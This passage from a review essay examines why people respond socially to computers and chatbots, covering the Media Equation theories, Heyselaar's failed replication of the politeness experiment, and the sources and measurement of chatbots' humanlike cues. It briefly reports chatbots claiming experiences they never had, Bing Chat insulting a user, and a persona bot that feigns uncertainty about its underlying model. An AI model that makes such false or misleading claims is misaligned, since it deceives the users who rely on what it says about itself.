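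The theory concerns what people attribute to a machine, so it needs a further step to explain how they treat it. Someone may suspect that a computer has moods and still be rude to it. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* reports that considering certain objects activated the same parts of the brain as thinking about other people's mental states. Epley took this to mean that seeing a mind in a machine may be more than a metaphor. The finding is suggestive, but a brain region can be active for several reasons, so its activity does not show that anyone believes the object has a mind.

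The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a larger role to the need to predict. A person playing a chess computer could in principle work out its next move from the physics of its circuits or the design of its program, but neither is practical during a game. It is far easier to treat the computer as an agent that knows the rules and wants to win, and to ask what such an agent would do. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He also held that having beliefs amounts to little more than being reliably predictable in this way, but a chess player can use the method without accepting that view.

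The intentional stance explains well why people say that a chatbot "thinks I meant the other file". On this account, people talk this way as long as it helps them predict the replies, and stop when another explanation works better, such as a lost internet connection. Expertise should make less difference than in the three-factor theory, because even a specialist cannot work out a language model's next reply by inspecting its billions of numerical settings. The intentional stance explains kindness poorly, because people can predict an agent without sparing its feelings, although they might be polite if they think it will improve the answers.

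### Knowing pretence

Clark and Fischer argue that people understand a social robot as a depiction of a social agent, as they do a hand puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. People keep track of the machinery, the features of it that are meant to represent something, and the character represented. When a man kicks a ball back and forth with Honda's robot Asimo, he knows that a machine is moving its foot and propelling the ball, but he plays along with the pretence that Asimo is passing to him. Clark and Fischer also include voice assistants such as Siri, so a chatbot would fit as well, with text as the puppet.

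Their best evidence is how quickly people switch between responding to a robot as a character and treating it as a machine. They describe a robot called Smooth that offered drinks in English to three Danish adults. When it played the word "Cheers!", one woman lifted her glass and answered "Cheers", although the robot had no arms to lift one. She then laughed and spoke to her companions in Danish, which would have been very impolite in front of an actual guest. In another study, 60% of children aged 9 to 15 said that a robot called Robovie had feelings, and 89% said that a person could sell it. These answers are easier to reconcile if a child thinks of the character when asked about feelings and of the machine when asked about selling it.

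Pretence also explains how people can have real emotions without mistaken beliefs. Clark and Fischer cite a study in which 150 women watched a five-minute clip from the film *Steel Magnolias* and about a fifth of them cried. They were sad about the character, who had lost a daughter, not about the actress. Reeves and Nass, by contrast, argued that viewers of frightening films first take the film as real and only then remind themselves that it isn't. But theatre audiences do not call an ambulance when Hamlet stabs Polonius, and it seems unlikely that they first have to remind themselves that the stabbing isn't real.

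Clark and Fischer also argue that social responses cannot be automatic, because people vary in how willing they are to respond. When robots greeted people, 97% responded in one study, 78% in the lobby of a concert hall and 40% in a study of a robotic wheelchair. But automatic responses can vary too, because they can depend on the strength of the cue and on the person, and these studies used different robots, settings and people. One person switching back and forth between social and non-social responses within a minute is better evidence of choice.

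Eng, Yam and Gray (2023) argue in *People treat social robots as real social agents* that people stop pretending once they are face to face with a robot. Visitors to a haunted house know that the werewolf is an actor and still scream when it chases them. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers told participants to switch off a robotic cat, which would erase its memories and personality. The cat pleaded with them, and some participants apologised or tried to reason with it. In another experiment, people went along with a robot that misjudged the length of a line.

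Apologising to the cat doesn't show that a person believes it is a social agent, since someone who was playing along would also apologise. The line judgements are harder for Clark and Fischer to explain, because playing along should not change anyone's answer about which line is longer. However, participants may have assumed that a robot measures well. *The now and future of social robots as depictions* (Malle and Zhao, 2023) raises the more basic objection that Clark and Fischer sometimes claim that robots are depictions and sometimes that people think of them as depictions. Only the second claim is about psychology, and the first could be true even if users never thought of a robot that way.

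Pretence also explains the Stanford findings only partly. It accounts for open acts such as a greeting, which people know they are performing. It is less convincing as an explanation of why people rate a computer one point higher when they answer on that computer than when they answer on another, because nobody experiences that as playing a part.

### What participants' denials show

Much of the case for automatic responses depends on participants' denials that they were polite to the computer, which seem to show that they were polite without knowing it. This inference is weak because each volunteer took part in only one condition. The researchers found the politeness by comparing groups, and a person who rated the tutor on the same computer could not know what rating they would have given on the other one. Participants would have denied being polite whether their ratings came from an automatic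 script or from a conscious thought such as "it did teach me something". They may also have been embarrassed, or may have taken the question to be whether being polite to machines is sensible.

People's limited knowledge of their own minds does not show that their social responses are automatic. Banks (2021) describes a 1977 paper in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson presented evidence that people have little or no introspective access to their thinking. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, when people deny responding socially, their denial is poor evidence that they did not. But it is equally poor evidence that the response was automatic, because people would also misreport the causes of things they did on purpose.

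"Automatic" can mean that people are unaware of a response, did not intend it, need no effort for it or cannot stop it. When people deny responding socially, their denials concern only awareness and intention. Reeves and Nass accepted that people can stop the response with effort. Researchers can test whether the response needs effort by giving people a second task at the same time, which should strengthen an effortless response or leave it unchanged. According to Xu and colleagues, Lee found that people under mental strain became more suspicious of a computer's feedback, the opposite of what mindlessness predicts. Lee also found that less analytical people responded more to flattery, as mindlessness does predict, but did not think this settled the question, because being less analytical is not the same as being mindless.

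Social responses to chatbots may also be both automatic and deliberate. Baumeister, Vohs and Masicampo (2014) argue that unconscious processes partly produce conscious ones and that psychologists should study how the two work together. For example, a person can decide to be nice to a chatbot and then use a stock phrase without thinking.

### Thanking a chatbot

Suppose a chatbot repairs a spreadsheet formula, and the user types "Thanks, that's perfect" and closes the window. The user has no further request, so the thanks cannot improve a later answer. The table shows how, under each account, the frequency of such thanks would change if the user were tired, alone, an expert on language models, or aware that no human would ever read the text. The researchers who proposed these accounts did not make these predictions, and some cells could be argued differently.

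| Account | Tired | Alone | Told that nobody reads the text | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindlessness | More thanks | No change | No change, unless the notice makes the user think | No change |
| Addressing the programmer | No change | No change | Thanks stop | Fewer, since no programmer wrote the reply |
| Mindful anthropomorphism | Fewer | No change | No change | Fewer |
| Three-factor theory | More | More, if the user is lonely | No change | Fewer |
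| Intentional stance | Rare | Rare | Rare | Rare |
| Knowing pretence | Fewer | Either way | No change | No change |
| Pleasing the experimenter | No change | Thanks stop outside a study | Fewer | Either way |

Tiredness increases mindless responses but reduces pretence, because a tired person is less likely to stop and consider that the chatbot has no use for thanks, and also less likely to bother keeping up a game. The three-factor theory also predicts more social responses from tired people, because correcting a first impression based on humans takes effort. Being alone can discourage pretence, because the user has nobody to share the joke with, but it can also encourage it, because there is nobody to feel silly in front of.

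The best way to test whether people are thanking a human is to tell them that nobody will read the text. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people made more effort to engage or appease an interviewer they believed was human rather than a computer, so believing that a human is present does affect behavior. However, both the programmer account and the experimenter account predict fewer thanks when people think nobody will read the text. To separate the two accounts, a researcher could tell one group that the experimenter will see the conversation but the developers never will, and tell another group the reverse.

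There is some evidence about experts, though it comes from older computers. Lombard and Xu cite a 2004 study in which people with more computer experience responded more favourably to a computer's flattery, the opposite of what mindful anthropomorphism would suggest. But using computers often is different from knowing how a language model produces a sentence, which is the knowledge that should matter for chatbots.

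The most informative participants would be experts on language models. Researchers could count how often rested and tired experts thank a chatbot in ordinary chat logs. If experts thank it mindlessly, the tired ones should do so more often than the rested ones. If they are knowingly playing along, the tired ones should do so less often. If their thanks depend on a considered belief that the chatbot has human qualities, most of them should rarely thank it.

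## The failed replication of the politeness experiment

All these accounts try to explain why people are polite to computers, and the politeness experiment was the best-known evidence that they are. In 2022, Heyselaar repeated the experiment with more than six times as many people and found no sign of politeness.

Heyselaar used the scripts and materials that the Stanford researchers had published. The 132 participants came from the research pool of Radboud University in the Netherlands and were 22.7 years old on average. Seventy-four rated the computer that had taught them on that same computer, and 58 rated it on an identical one in the next room. If the first group had been polite, its ratings would have been higher and less varied than the second group's.

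| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| People per group (same / different computer) | 10 / 10 | 74 / 58 |
| Average rating, same computer | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Average rating, different computer | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Spread of ratings, same computer | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Spread of ratings, different computer | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Effect size (Cohen's d) | about 1.6 | −0.03 |
| 95% interval for d | 0.6 to 2.6 | −0.37 to 0.31 |

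The small difference in spread was not statistically significant and was in the opposite direction from the prediction. Heyselaar repeated the analysis with equal numbers in the two groups and reached the same conclusion.

### What the result rules out

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The original experiment had a t value of 3.5 with ten people per group, which gives a d of 3.5 × √(2/10), or about 1.6. If ratings follow a bell curve, an average person in the same-computer group would have given a higher rating than about 94% of the other group.

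With ten people per group, a difference is statistically significant only if d is at least 0.94. If the true effect were 0.5, about 18% of such experiments would detect it, and all of those would overestimate it, most by a factor of two or more.

The 95% interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. The two intervals in the table do not overlap. An experiment of Heyselaar's size would detect even an effect of 0.6 more than 90% of the time, but an effect of 0.2 only about 20% of the time. The replication therefore rules out the large effect that made the original famous, though people may still be slightly kinder to a computer that asks about itself.

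Heyselaar's title, *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, is broader than the experiment's result. The experiment tested only one social rule, and Heyselaar acknowledges that researchers still need to repeat the experiments on the others.

### Why the effect did not appear

The original result may have been a false positive, or a small effect that looked larger because the sample was small. Its 95% interval doesn't correct for selection, so if the experiment became famous because its result was unusually large, the true effect could be well below 0.6. However, the Stanford laboratory found the same pattern with a recorded voice. If the true effect were 0.5, two experiments with ten people per group would both find a significant effect only about 3% of the time. So either the effect was large in the 1990s, or some failed experiments went unpublished.

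This explanation gives no particular reason to expect people to be very polite to chatbots, whether the chatbots are new or familiar. Any effect would probably be small, and researchers would need about 394 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of d = 0.2.

Heyselaar prefers the explanation that the effect was real but occurs only while a technology is new. The Stanford students used email and word processors every day, but a computer that behaved at all socially was new to them. People often rate a new technology highly at first and lose their enthusiasm as they get used to it. Heyselaar notes that people responded socially to a talking navigation system in a 2005 study and to a lost robot asking for help in a 2016 study, but not to robots in a 2021 study.

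This pattern depends on deciding afterwards which technologies were new. Robots count as new in 2016 and familiar in 2021, but Heyselaar co-authored a study with data from 2021 in which none of the participants had ever interacted with a social robot.

Enthusiasm for new technology also cannot explain the original result by itself, because both Stanford groups used the same new program and should have been equally enthusiastic. Their ratings were also no higher than those in 2022. To explain the result, novelty would have to make people apply the rule of politeness to the machine, perhaps because they have not yet learned how else to treat it. That is possible, but an experiment in 2022 cannot show whether the effect faded or never existed. The replication also took place in a different country, and students in the Netherlands may have been less interested in facts about American teenagers.

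If novelty explains the politeness, people new to chatbots should be more polite to them than experienced users are, and politeness should decline as chatbots become ordinary. Heyselaar warns that applications designed to be social partners might stop working within a generation.

Heyselaar also suggests that participants may have been polite in both conditions. People now expect computers to be connected, so they may have assumed that the first computer could access whatever they typed into the second. The averages fit this idea, since both groups in 2022 gave about the same rating as the politer group at Stanford, but ratings from different countries and decades are hard to compare. The rule also depends on who is asking, not only on who finds out. Reeves and Nass expected voters to be franker with a pollster than with Mayor Koch, even though he could read the results, but a poll is at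 least anonymous.

Users could easily make the same assumption about chatbots. They might be as kind on a separate feedback form as in the chat because they expect the company to link the two. If so, they should be more frank on the form once a researcher convinces them that the chatbot will never have access to it.

The last possibility is that people still respond socially to machines, but a bare desktop computer no longer gives them enough cues. Students who had grown up with smartphones may have seen the plain-text program as just another form to fill in. People should then be more polite to chatbots than they were to the desktop, even after chatbots stop being new. They should be less polite if designers remove the chatbots' names and first-person language. If this explanation is right, people would still respond socially to chatbots, but Reeves and Nass's claim that very simple media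 are enough would no longer hold.

### Scripts for dealing with machines

In *Building a Stronger CASA*, Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) had already proposed a reason why people might stop treating computers like people. They argue that people borrow scripts from their dealings with one another, but also learn separate scripts for machines and apply those just as mindlessly.

They give three reasons why such scripts would have developed since the 1990s. People have far more experience with computers (the share of American households with one rose from under 40% in 1997 to over 80% in 2016). Machines have become more humanlike. And people now deal repeatedly with the same voice assistant or robot, which can adapt to them, so they can learn what it responds to. A script for machines is useful because it includes facts that a human script leaves out, such as that a machine has no feelings.

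The proposal could explain Heyselaar's result even if the participants didn't think carefully about their answers. A student who has rated hundreds of apps and deliveries on a screen may have a routine for doing so, and this routine doesn't include sparing the feelings of whoever is asking. The original theory implies that an impolite participant must have stopped to think, but under this proposal the participant may have been as mindless as the Stanford students and followed a different habit.

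The theory is weak because it can now explain almost any result, attributing politeness toward a machine to a human script and a lack of politeness to a machine script. Gambino and colleagues say that researchers have yet to identify what scripts exist, and they recommend open-ended methods and studies that follow people over time. Until someone writes down a script for chatbots in advance, the proposal makes only general predictions. It predicts that experienced users will treat chatbots in similar ways and keep their habits even when a particular chatbot works differently. Gambino and colleagues add that people might also begin to apply these habits to one another, treating each other like computers.

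### Other replications

Heyselaar describes the 2022 experiment as the first direct replication. A public atlas of replications lists one attempt to replicate the journal article by Nass et al., a 2020 experiment that tested the same idea with robots, and records it as failed. That failure weakens the explanations based on novelty and social cues. Robots are newer to most people than desktop computers and give more social cues, so participants should have been polite to them if only novelty or stronger cues had been missing. An exaggerated original effect explains both failures more simply, though they do not rule out a small effect.

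The favours experiment has also been difficult to replicate. In *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012) repeated part of it with psychology students at the University of Utah, who ranked objects by how useful they would be for surviving in a desert. For some students, the computer appeared to search 647 database entries, displayed relevant facts and gave them 47 points out of 50. For others, it appeared to search only 89 entries, displayed useless facts, such as that early flashlights sold poorly, and gave them 13 points. The students could then help the computer by ranking sets of three colours by brightness, stopping whenever they liked.

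Participants ranked about 11 sets on average, and the helpful computer did not receive significantly more help than the unhelpful one. This is weaker evidence than Heyselaar's. With 24 and 30 people in the two groups, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Gerritsen and colleagues also excluded the seven students who had done by far the most favours, which could have hidden an effect if most of them had used the helpful computer. The experiment also had no second computer to help, so it could not repeat Fogg and Nass's comparison between helping the computer that had done the search and helping an identical one.

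In *One size fits all?*, Nientimp, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested everyday consideration by lending 32 people a small robot called Cozmo for three days. Before and after, participants chose one item from sets of three, such as two blue pens and a black one, knowing that the robot would choose next. Taking a blue pen was considerate because it left the robot both colours to choose from. After three days, participants saw the robot as more humanlike but were no more considerate towards it.

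But people may also have thought that a robot has no use for a pen. In a second study, Nientimp and colleagues used items that people had judged to be about as valuable to a robot as to a human, and participants made more considerate choices overall than in earlier studies. A general problem with the method behind CASA is that replacing the person with a machine can make a good psychological test meaningless. Researchers may then learn little from a failed test about how people treat machines.

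*Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) reports a close replication of an earlier study of brands' chatbots that write in a conversational, human style. The style still made the chatbot seem more like a social presence, and people liked the brand more as a result. However, the replication was only partial, and the effects were generally smaller than in the earlier study.

### Comparisons with human partners

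Most of the Stanford experiments had no group that dealt with a human, but many later studies have one. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined 146 studies in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial agent that performed equally well. The agents included chatbots, robots and virtual characters, some of them secretly operated by people. The results are given in Hedges' g, which is close to Cohen's d. A negative number means a weaker response to the agent than to a human.

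| Response | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Helping or benefiting the partner | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Acting morally or feeling guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Finding the partner likeable | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Trusting the partner, in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Adapting to the partner | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 |
| Disclosing personal information | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 |

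People were clearly less generous to agents than to humans, for example when splitting a sum of money, and results were largely consistent across the nine studies of such behaviour. But they relied on agents, adapted to them and confided in them about as much as they did with humans. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people value agents as highly as humans for what they can do, but not for their own sake. A polite rating benefits only the computer, so politeness belongs with the responses that are weaker towards machines.

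These results contradict the claim that people treat computers identically to humans, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that people apply some social rules to computers. Someone may give a chatbot less than they would give a person, but still more than pure self-interest would suggest. Some of the gap also comes from asking people to imagine an interaction. People rated agents much lower than humans on qualities such as rapport and empathy in imagined interactions (g = −0.71), but there was no detectable difference in real ones (g = 0.08). The studies date from 2003 to 2024, so most cannot have used current language models.

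Research on customers is similarly mixed. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 943 effect sizes from 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms in marketing, and found that customers can be sceptical of automated agents while valuing their performance. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, 2026) notes that customers still tend to react more negatively to automated agents than to human ones.

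### The missing test with a language model

No published experiment appears to have run the politeness test with a language model, comparing people who rate a chatbot in the same conversation with people who rate it elsewhere. Researchers could do this cheaply, but they would have to decide whether a different machine means a new conversation with the same model, the same model under another name, or another company's chatbot. Stanford participants identified a computer more by its voice than by the physical machine, so a new name and manner might matter more to users than a new model.

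The experiment could also separate the explanations for Heyselaar's result. Telling some participants that the second chatbot shares nothing with the first would test whether people are polite to both because they expect their answers to get back to the first. Recruiting both newcomers and daily users would test whether politeness depends on novelty, and removing the chatbot's name and first-person language for some participants would test whether it depends on stronger cues. Two more groups with a human tutor would measure how much kinder people are to a person who asks the same question.

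## Where a chatbot's humanlike cues come from

To test whether people's politeness toward a chatbot depends on its social cues, a researcher has to remove some of those cues, which requires knowing what they are and what produces them. A name is easy to remove, but fluent sentences are not, because a chatbot would be useless without them.

### The cues in a chatbot's replies

The most basic cues are fluent language, turn-taking and replies that fit what the user has just written. Most chatbots also call themselves "I", apologise for mistakes, make jokes, express sympathy for users' troubles and bring up things users mentioned earlier. Some have described experiences they could not have had. In *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) quote a reply in which Google's Bard claimed to recall what happened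 "once I started trying higher-quality incense".

DeVrio and colleagues collected 395 replies from 50 sources, all of which journalists, researchers or social media users had described as humanlike or harmful. At least two researchers labelled each reply, and the team then grouped the labels into 19 types of expression that could lead people to anthropomorphise a system. These include obvious types, such as expressions of emotion, friendship or having a body, and less obvious ones, such as claiming a right to privacy, following social conventions or showing awareness that time has passed.

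The taxonomy shows the range of cues well, but not how common or powerful they are. The researchers looked for striking replies, and 15 of the 50 sources concern Microsoft's Bing Chat, which generated the reply "You are being persistent and annoying." They also labelled anything that somebody might see as humanlike, and did not test how users reacted.

They also observe that a denial can be a humanlike cue. A user who reads "I'm just a language model!" learns that no human is present, but the sentence also suggests a speaker who can reflect on what it is. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026), which sorts AI replies into 17 humanlike behaviours, likewise counts "As an AI language model, I" as self-referential language. A disclaimer may therefore correct a user's beliefs about a chatbot without making it seem less like a person.

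Nearly all of these cues consist of text, which Lombard and Xu rank as secondary. The exception is responsiveness, which for a chatbot includes the timing of its replies and how closely each message follows from the last. By this ranking, a chatbot's ability to give a relevant answer should matter more than whether it says "I" or makes a joke. Lombard and Xu report that informal or warm language evokes stronger social responses than formal or cold language, and that self-references and fillers such as "um" also strengthen these responses. They concede that research has not yet established a full ranking of cues.

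Speech adds a primary cue. According to Lombard and Xu, a human-sounding voice evokes stronger social responses than a machine-sounding one, even if both are synthetic. The same sentence from a chatbot should then have a stronger social effect in a human-sounding voice. A voice also conveys an accent and usually a gender, which text can leave out. But a voice may not strengthen every social response, since it made no difference to how polite people were in research at Stanford.

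### Training on human writing and preferences

Language models learn from human writing, in which "I" nearly always refers to a person. To predict such writing well, a model must be able to produce apologies, jokes and memories. This probably explains Bard's reply about incense, which reads like a hobbyist's forum post. Before post-training, a model has no settled character and can continue a love letter as readily as a software manual.

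Post-training makes some of these ways of writing more likely than others. Developers typically train the model on example conversations, then collect pairs of replies and have a person or another model choose between them. Further training makes the model more likely to write replies like the chosen ones. If those replies tend to be warm, the model will become warmer, even if nobody set out to make it seem human.

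In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026), Arora, Schluter and colleagues tested how such training affects humanlike language. They combined four public datasets of preferred and rejected replies and used a language model to identify the values each reply expressed. For each of 15 values, including humour, honesty and respect for the law, they built a training set in which the preferred reply always expressed that value. They trained eight models on each set.

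Training models to express any of the 15 values increased humanlike language, mostly by adding empathy and validation (telling users that their feelings or opinions are legitimate). As a side effect, one model trained to be humorous claimed more often to have a physical body. However, Arora and colleagues compared the trained models with the originals, not with models that had received the same amount of training on random pairs. Some of the increase may therefore come from further training on this kind of conversation, regardless of the value. The trained models were also instructed to express the value, which could have contributed.

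In the original datasets, when only one reply in a pair expressed empathy, it was the rejected reply 53% of the time. This does not fit the simple explanation that models learn empathy because people reward it. But the empathy labels were poor, and human annotators confirmed only 38% of those they checked. Arora and colleagues suggest that people expect empathy from an assistant and notice it only when the amount is unusual.

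Developers can also train for humanlike language directly. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes rewarding models for humanlike replies, then reversing the sign of the reward to train them to reply in a less humanlike way. *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (2026) reports that training for humanlike language helped a small model write short, natural messages that suited its persona. On a strict overall test, the model beat one three times its size without the training. But it still lost track of earlier facts and failed to move conversations forward, so a humanlike style seems easier to train than the ability to sustain a long conversation.

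### Names, memory and the chat window

Companies often build chatbots on models that another company has trained. They can give the chatbot a name and a manner in a system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The effect of such instructions depends on earlier post-training. When Arora and colleagues instructed the model OLMo 2 to express a particular value, the version without post-training did so in 1.6% of its texts, no more than without the instruction. In the fully post-trained version, the same kind of instruction raised the figure from 2.7% to 53.8%.

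OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document about how its models should behave, gives an example of such a persona. A company calls its chatbot Fred and doesn't want users to know which OpenAI model it runs on. If a user asks, OpenAI considers it acceptable for the chatbot to answer that it isn't sure and is "just a bot named Fred". The user may think the chatbot is being modest and doesn't know, although the company decided what it would disclose.

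Memory comes largely from the software around the model. With each new message, the software sends the model the conversation so far, sometimes with notes from earlier conversations. In another example from OpenAI, a saved note that the user supports the San Francisco Giants lets the chatbot answer a question about "the giants" as a friend would, without asking which team.

Drawing on earlier messages can also make a chatbot seem concerned about the user. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, had a simulated user tell OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks and then discuss practical matters for several messages. When the user said it needed to find the instructions for a project, the model advised stopping if the search set off another attack. A user might find this attentive or intrusive, and Kwok and colleagues did not test which.

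The chat window adds cues of its own. It usually resembles the apps people use to message their friends, and some windows display moving dots while the user waits, as if someone were typing. Language models generate text piece by piece, so displaying a reply gradually partly reflects how they work. The dots are purely a design choice, and researchers could remove them without changing the reply.

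The table gives the most likely sources of each cue. Few experiments have separated these sources, so several entries are inferences from how developers build chatbots.

| Cue | Most likely sources |
|---|---|
| Fluent language | Human writing |
| "I" | Human writing, kept by post-training |
| Turn-taking | Example conversations in post-training, and the chat window |
| Replies that fit | Human writing and post-training, with the earlier messages supplied by software |
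| Claims of feeling or experience | Human writing, sometimes a persona; post-training can reduce or increase them |
| Empathy and apology | Human writing, made more frequent by post-training |
| Humour | Human writing, adjusted by post-training or a persona |
| Memory | Software that supplies earlier messages and saved notes |
| Name | The developer or the system prompt |
| Typing indicator | The interface |
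| Voice | A speech system, with a voice chosen by the developer |

### Developers' policies on feelings

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The October 2025 version lets a chatbot answer "how are you?" naturally if the user is unlikely to mistake it for a human. It forbids white lies and recommends phrases such as "I think" and "I believe" when an answer may be wrong.

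In the essay *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, Joanne Jang of OpenAI wrote that the company wants ChatGPT to be warm and thoughtful without trying to form emotional bonds. OpenAI does not want it to have a fictional past, romantic interests or a fear of death, because these would encourage confusion and unhealthy dependence. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaves the question of AI consciousness consciously unanswered*, the company intends words such as "think" and "remember" only as metaphors that non-experts can understand.

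This line is hard to draw in practice. OpenAI approves of replies such as "I'd love to help with that!" to someone who wants a Valentine's card, and "I'm really sorry you're going through this" to someone who has cheated on a girlfriend. Read literally, both report feelings, but OpenAI presumably regards them as ordinary courtesy, as they often are between people. DeVrio and colleagues point out that thanks and apologies express emotion only if the reader takes them as sincere, which a developer cannot control.

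Policies also describe what developers want, which may differ from what their models do. Jang admitted that ChatGPT apologises more often than intended. OpenAI trains its models to explain that AI consciousness is a complex question, but The Decoder reports that they often just answer "no".

*SpecEval* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it uses a written set of principles to train character traits such as "curiosity, open-mindedness, and thoughtfulness" into its Claude models. Such traits may improve a model's answers, but they may also make it more humanlike than the developer intended. When Arora and colleagues trained another company's model to be open-minded, it expressed more empathy and emotion than it did after training on any other value.

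### Measuring humanlike behaviour

Researchers can measure the result of this training and design by counting humanlike behaviours in a chatbot's replies. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnthroBench, a test that tracks 14 kinds of behaviour. Four are signs of personhood: saying "I" and claiming to be sentient, to have a past or to have relationships. Three are claims to have emotions, desires or agency, and three are claims to have a body, to move or to sense things. The last four build a relationship with the user: showing empathy, offering validation, relating to the user's experiences, and calling the user a friend or partner.

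The researchers wrote 120 opening questions, such as what the chatbot had most enjoyed doing as a child, and adapted each to eight situations, including planning a trip and coping with burnout. This gave 960 conversations per chatbot. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, played the user for five exchanges, with instructions to be casual and avoid flattery. Three language models then judged whether each reply contained each behaviour, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two found it. A program counted "I" and similar pronouns instead.

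To check the model judges, Ibrahim and colleagues had 37 people rate a sample of 924 exchanges, with three raters for each. The judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. This supports the judges' labels for claims about a childhood or a body, but much less for empathy, because the human raters barely agreed about it. In the table, an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement between raters, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Precision shows how reliable the judges' combined labels were when checked against the majority human rating.

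| Behaviour | Raters' agreement | Alpha | Judges' precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal history | 87% | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Physical movement | 84% | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Emotions | 71% | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Validation | 70% | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Empathy | 56% | 0.11 | 0.64 |

The test covered four chatbots from 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large), and their results were similar. Relationship-building was the most common category, followed by the use of "I". Only two behaviours, validation and first-person pronouns, appeared in more than half of every chatbot's replies. Humanlike behaviour was most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that developers use similar post-training, which discourages talk of a family or childhood and encourages friendliness. This is consistent with OpenAI's stated policy.

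For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the chatbot's first reply, so tests with a single question would miss a lot, as the researchers say. This does not show that chatbots become more humanlike as a conversation continues. If a behaviour had the same chance of appearing in every reply, below about 48%, more than half of its first appearances would still come after the first reply.

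The researchers also tested whether users notice these behaviours. In a study of 1,101 people, those who talked to a version of Gemini instructed to display the behaviours rated it as more humanlike (4.00 out of 5) than those who talked to a version instructed to avoid them (3.25). This supports the list as a whole but cannot show which behaviours matter, because the instructions changed all of them at once.

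Kwok and colleagues applied AnthroBench and two other tests to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They compared the replies the models gave simulated users with those of human supporters in an existing collection of emotional-support conversations. All eight models scored higher than the humans on empathy and validation. Results were mixed on relating to the user's experiences, and some models scored lower than the humans.

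The models also tended to keep offering comfort after the conversation had moved on. In one example, GPT-4.1 responded to a remark about a tight budget with practical encouragement, but when the user had earlier confided something painful, it responded to a similar remark by telling them not to lose heart. By contrast, a human supporter in another conversation reassured someone about a test and then asked what their score was.

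The safest conclusion from these results is that recent models write more of the phrases that judges recognise as empathic. The results do not show that the models are better at comforting people, because the human supporters were talking to real people with different problems, and language models did the scoring. The models' replies may also have been longer, which would give them more room for sympathetic phrases.

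### The dispute over humanlike design

The main argument for humanlike cues is that people already know how to talk to one another. DeVrio and colleagues explain that designers have long used these cues so that people don't have to learn a new way of interacting. Lombard and Xu add that communicating with a machine takes less mental effort when it resembles ordinary human communication.

Critics worry that users may overestimate what a system can do, confide in it without understanding the privacy risks, or come to depend on it emotionally. Ease of use can also serve the company more than the user. DeVrio and colleagues note that companies may have commercial reasons to make systems humanlike, such as getting a customer to complete a purchase.

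Both sides have a point, and the balance depends on the cue. A chatbot needs fluent language and relevant replies to be useful. A claim to have had a childhood is false and doesn't help a user plan a trip. "I think" is harder to judge, because it signals that an answer may be wrong but also suggests a mind that knows its own limits. Empathy is probably the hardest case, because the same sentence may comfort one user and encourage dependence in another. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise consider "I" relatively harmless and worry more about claims to inner states and expressions of attachment.

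Removing cues also has limits. Even the version of Gemini instructed to avoid "I", empathy and any claim to feelings scored slightly above the neutral point of the scale. DeVrio and colleagues argue that all language is fundamentally human, and that trying to define what makes a machine seem human can dehumanise some people. If designers treat blunt, unemotional language as the mark of a machine, people who naturally talk that way may seem less human too.

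## What happens when humanlike cues are added or removed

Supporters and critics of humanlike design both assume that humanlike cues change how people treat a chatbot. Researchers can test this by giving people versions of the same chatbot that differ only in these cues. The result depends on which outcome they measure, and the literature often groups four different outcomes together.

People can judge that a chatbot seems human, engage with it (for example, by writing longer messages or coming back the next day), trust it, or rely on it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) defines trust as an attitude towards an agent under uncertainty, and reliance as a choice about what to do. A patient may trust a chatbot's medical knowledge and still call a doctor, and a tourist may doubt its directions but follow them because there is nobody else to ask. The Media Equation concerns people who know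 they are dealing with a machine, so it doesn't require a chatbot to seem human.

### What people notice in a chatbot

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test, which covers 3,500 people in two studies. In the first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted in their own languages with a chatbot running on a 2024 version of GPT-4o. They talked for four to five minutes about everyday topics such as food. Participants knew it was a chatbot, and its instructions stopped it from claiming to be human or to have a body or emotions.

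Afterwards, 68% rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious to some degree. The researchers also asked people to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, and the answers were mostly about the conversation itself.

| Aspect | Share of people who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Conversation flow | 32.1% |
| Grasp of the user's perspective | 24.4% |
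| Response speed | 22.5% |
| Authenticity | 18.4% |
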